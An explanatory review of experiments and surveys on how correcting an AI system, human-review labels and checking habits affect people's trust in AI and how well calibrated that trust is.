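People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether the system had improved, worsened or stayed the same. Both effects were statistically significant but small. Making corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust.

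Participants noticed whether the detector was getting better or worse, yet their trust at the end did not differ measurably between a detector that had improved to 90% accuracy and one that had dropped to 70%. Every version made 18 mistakes in total, so equal trust was reasonable for the session as a whole. But someone deciding whether to use the detector on the next picture should have trusted the improved one more.

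The researchers excluded anyone who had often misjudged which pictures were wrong, so such errors probably do not explain the low estimates. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections made the mistakes easier to remember, because wrong pictures took more work than correct ones. The extra work may also have annoyed people. Participants whose detector improved agreed more strongly that it had used their corrections than those whose detector stayed the same, so they probably credited their feedback with an improvement it had not caused.

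### Three further experiments

In the 2020 study, the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from them, and either could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, separated the two in an experiment with 107 people and a detector that was always 80% accurate. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only marked pictures as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers told only some participants that the system was learning. The researchers reused data from the 2020 study for two of the four combinations, so this is only partly a new test.

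Telling participants that the system was learning made no measurable difference, although those who were told this agreed only mildly that it used their feedback (4.7 out of 7). Participants who made corrections judged the system's change over the three rounds more negatively. The effects on trust and estimated accuracy were not significant, though the effect on estimated accuracy came close. The abstract still presents lower trust and lower perceived accuracy as findings, but the evidence for them comes from the 2020 study. The new experiment does not refute the 2020 result, because it had fewer participants and could easily have missed an effect that small.

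The other two experiments used text. A simple classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages. One group of participants gave no feedback for the system to use. A second group corrected wrong topics and rated how relevant the words were, and a third also chose better words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the system would update between rounds, which again was untrue.

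| Experiment | People | Effect of giving more feedback on trust | Effect on estimated accuracy | Change that people perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower | Lower | In line with the real change |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | Not significant | Not significant | Worse, though accuracy was constant |
| Text, online workers | 144 | Not significant | Not significant | Better, though accuracy was constant |
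| Text, students | 94 | Not significant | Not significant | Better, though accuracy was constant |

The type of feedback made no measurable difference in either text experiment. In both, people thought the system was improving when it was not. The researchers varied the order of the passages for the students, so an easy final round can't explain this impression. Giving feedback can't explain it either, because the group that gave none had the same impression. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people came to accept the system's reasoning as they saw more of it. If so, familiarity alone can lead people to trust a system more than they should.

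### Does the subjectivity of the task matter?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between the face and text results to how subjective the feedback was. A box either contains a face or it doesn't, so people who correct boxes are fixing obvious mistakes. People can disagree about which five words best identify a history passage, so those who change the words may feel that they are shaping the system to their own way of working.

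This explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't establish it. The researchers changed the medium, the task and the number of items along with the subjectivity, and the text system also explained its answers. They acknowledge that they did not control for subjectivity directly. The 2026 face experiment also found no significant effect on trust, so there is less to explain than the paper's title suggests.

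One group in the text experiments provides a partial test of the subjectivity account. These people corrected wrong topics, which were objective mistakes because every passage clearly belonged to one subject. If the account were right, they should have trusted the system less than people who gave no feedback, but they did not. However, choosing the other of two topics takes much less effort than redrawing a box, so the correction may have been too slight to affect trust.

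Another explanation is that people pay more attention to the items they have to work on. In the face task, only the wrong pictures required extra work. In the text task, people could also improve the list of words for correct passages, so the mistakes would have stood out less. A better experiment would give two groups the same photographs and detector, and have one group correct missing faces while the other adjusts something with no right answer, such as how tightly each box should frame a face.

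### When a little control increases use

Other research has found that people are more willing to use a system they can correct. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high school students' scores on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants earned more for better predictions. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

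| What participants could do to the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Laboratory study: nothing | 32% |
| Laboratory study: change 10 of the 20 | 73% |
| Laboratory study: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online study: nothing | 47% |
| Online study: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online study: adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online study: adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

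Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its predictions by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though 2 percentiles is small compared with the typical error of 17.5. People apparently wanted some control but cared little how much. Those who could adjust the predictions were also more accurate on average, because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who could modify the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model predicted better than they did.

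These results are compatible with the 2020 face experiment. In the first two studies, Dietvorst and colleagues measured a choice people made before using the model, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues measured opinions after people had corrected 18 visible mistakes. The forecasters also didn't know the students' real scores, so adjusting a prediction never showed them that the model was wrong. Their changes affected the result they were paid for, while redrawing a box around a face brought participants no benefit.

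People's use of a model can also differ from their stated trust in it. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model were much more likely to use it than people who could not, but the groups did not differ notably in their confidence in the model or their estimates of its error.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) let 292 people choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and their preference for it was 7 percentage points stronger when they could monitor and adjust the recommendations. But being able to adjust them made the final decisions less accurate, and people were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the worst. Sele and Chugunova suggest that this trade-off between uptake and accuracy depends on how reliable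 the algorithm is, how expert the person is and whether the person can examine the information behind a recommendation.

### Telling people that a human has reviewed the output

Patients and readers usually can't correct an AI's output. At most, they learn that somebody has reviewed it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested the effect of such information on 2,280 people in two experiments. Everyone read the same answers to four medical questions, on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. Depending on the group, the answers were labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or an AI with a doctor's involvement. In the second experiment, the third label described a chatbot whose answers a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented.

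People rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a doctor alone. They rated it no higher on either measure when they thought it came from an AI and a doctor together than when they thought it came from an AI alone. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved, with or without a doctor.

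The third label was the accurate one for all the answers. ChatGPT had drafted them, and a doctor had edited them and checked their medical accuracy. People who knew about the doctor's review did not judge the answers more favorably.

Other studies suggest that human involvement does raise trust. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment, apparently the one by Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo, in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when they were assured that humans would keep the final decision. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, identifies sixteen articles that link trust in medical AI to validation by a professional. According to In-Mind, there is strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI. But In-Mind cites only two sources for its claim that people feel more comfortable when a human is involved, and one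 is the study by Reis and colleagues, which found no gain in rated reliability from adding a doctor to an AI.

The wording probably matters, because telling readers that a person decides promises them more than telling them that a person has revised the text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), where people judged comments for faulty reasoning, average trust in the commenter was 3.69 with the label "Human", 3.39 with "Human+AI", 3.06 with "AI+Human" and 2.93 with "AI". The last two figures are too close to show that adding "Human" after "AI" raised trust. Comments with no label scored lowest, at 2.83, so in this experiment the "Human" label raised average trust and the "AI" label did not lower it.

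The effect of a label also depends on what people expected. A mention of human review may reassure someone who expected a fully automatic system, since some researchers cited in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) think readers take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody supervised the text. Someone who expected a doctor, however, may notice only the AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians described as using AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. All three uses lowered the physician's trustworthiness rating, from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66, even though a human was in charge. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 further experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

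### Is the trust earned?

A "reviewed by a human" label shows that a review took place, but not how many errors it removed. If reviewers correct only slightly more errors than they introduce, the label should barely raise calibrated trust. If they introduce more than they correct, as can happen with a very accurate system, even a truthful label is a reason to trust the output slightly less.

People may reasonably value a reviewer for other reasons. In-Mind's article notes that patients may expect a doctor to explain a decision, change it or answer for it if something goes wrong. These expectations can also be mistaken, because a doctor may understand the AI's reasoning no better than the patient does, or may have no authority to overrule it.

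None of these experiments on labels varied how good the review was, so they can't show whether people would trust an effective reviewer more than an ineffective one. In the study by Reis and colleagues, every group saw identical advice, so the differences in rated reliability came from the label alone. A layperson who can't judge medical advice has to rely partly on its source, so these ratings weren't foolish. An organisation could make the label more informative by publishing the error rate after review, measured on a random sample of cases.

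### Who checks AI output, and why

People who doubt an AI can also check its answers themselves. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy.

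The survey also asked people to say in their own words whether they checked the results. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, but only 13% said "always". About a quarter of them mentioned comparing the results with other sources, often through a search engine. Some checked because they had seen mistakes before, because the task was important or because an error would embarrass them at work. Those who didn't check often said that the task was trivial, that they trusted the AI or that checking would waste the time it had saved.

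Some of these habits can make trust less accurate. In the survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 200 answers and only 5 of them look odd. Someone who checks only the answers that look odd will find at most 5 mistakes and may conclude that the AI is wrong 2.5% of the time, when the real figure is 10%. Other respondents said they checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. Once they stop, they find fewer mistakes and may take this as proof that they were right to stop.

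Trust was closely related to people's general attitude towards AI. The odds of high trust were 21 times as high among those who considered AI very or extremely useful as among those who did not find it useful, although the estimate is imprecise. The survey can't show whether people trust a tool because they like it or like it because it has worked well for them.

Kelley and colleagues also found that people preferred advice to check results over warnings that AI makes mistakes. This is useful for writing notices, but they did not test whether the preferred wording leads to more checking. Mistakes may also be harder to spot in current models than in those of May 2025, which would make suspicion a less reliable way to catch them.

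Requiring people to approve an output doesn't ensure that they examine it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built that uses AI agents to search for research papers and write a review of them. Users have to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but can approve each with a single confirmation. After about 15 minutes with the tool, 63 people, mostly researchers and students, rated how much they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking". The average rating was 3.02 out of 5, and 35% gave a 4 or 5.

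The 35% is not clear evidence of automation bias, because Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate the summaries were. If the summaries were excellent, those users may have been right and the doubtful ones too cautious. The question was also ambiguous, because some people may have understood "additional" to mean checks beyond the three approvals. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more, but the correlation was modest (0.30) and nobody completed a full review.

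### What self-reported trust cannot show

Irlenbusch (2026) notes in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, that the value of AI depends on whether people rely on it appropriately. Questionnaires do not measure this, because people who say they distrust an AI may still use it, and people who say they check its output may do so carelessly. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, people were less willing to follow advice labelled as AI, yet 18.5% of them saved a link to the AI service, compared with 19.3% for the doctors' service. Saving a link is also weak evidence of trust, since curiosity alone could explain it.

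People's average trust in an AI can match its average accuracy even when they judge individual answers poorly. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right, and two reviewers each accept 80 answers. The first accepts the 80 correct answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones. The second chooses at random, so accepts about 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. Both might say they trust the AI about 80% of the time, but the second rejects only about 4 of the 20 wrong answers.

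To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers need to know which outputs are right and record which ones people accept. They also need to vary how reliable the system is, because a person who always trusts an AI 80% will seem well calibrated if the only AI in the experiment is 80% accurate. The 2020 face experiment varied accuracy across rounds but measured trust only once, at the end, and never asked participants to rely on the detector.
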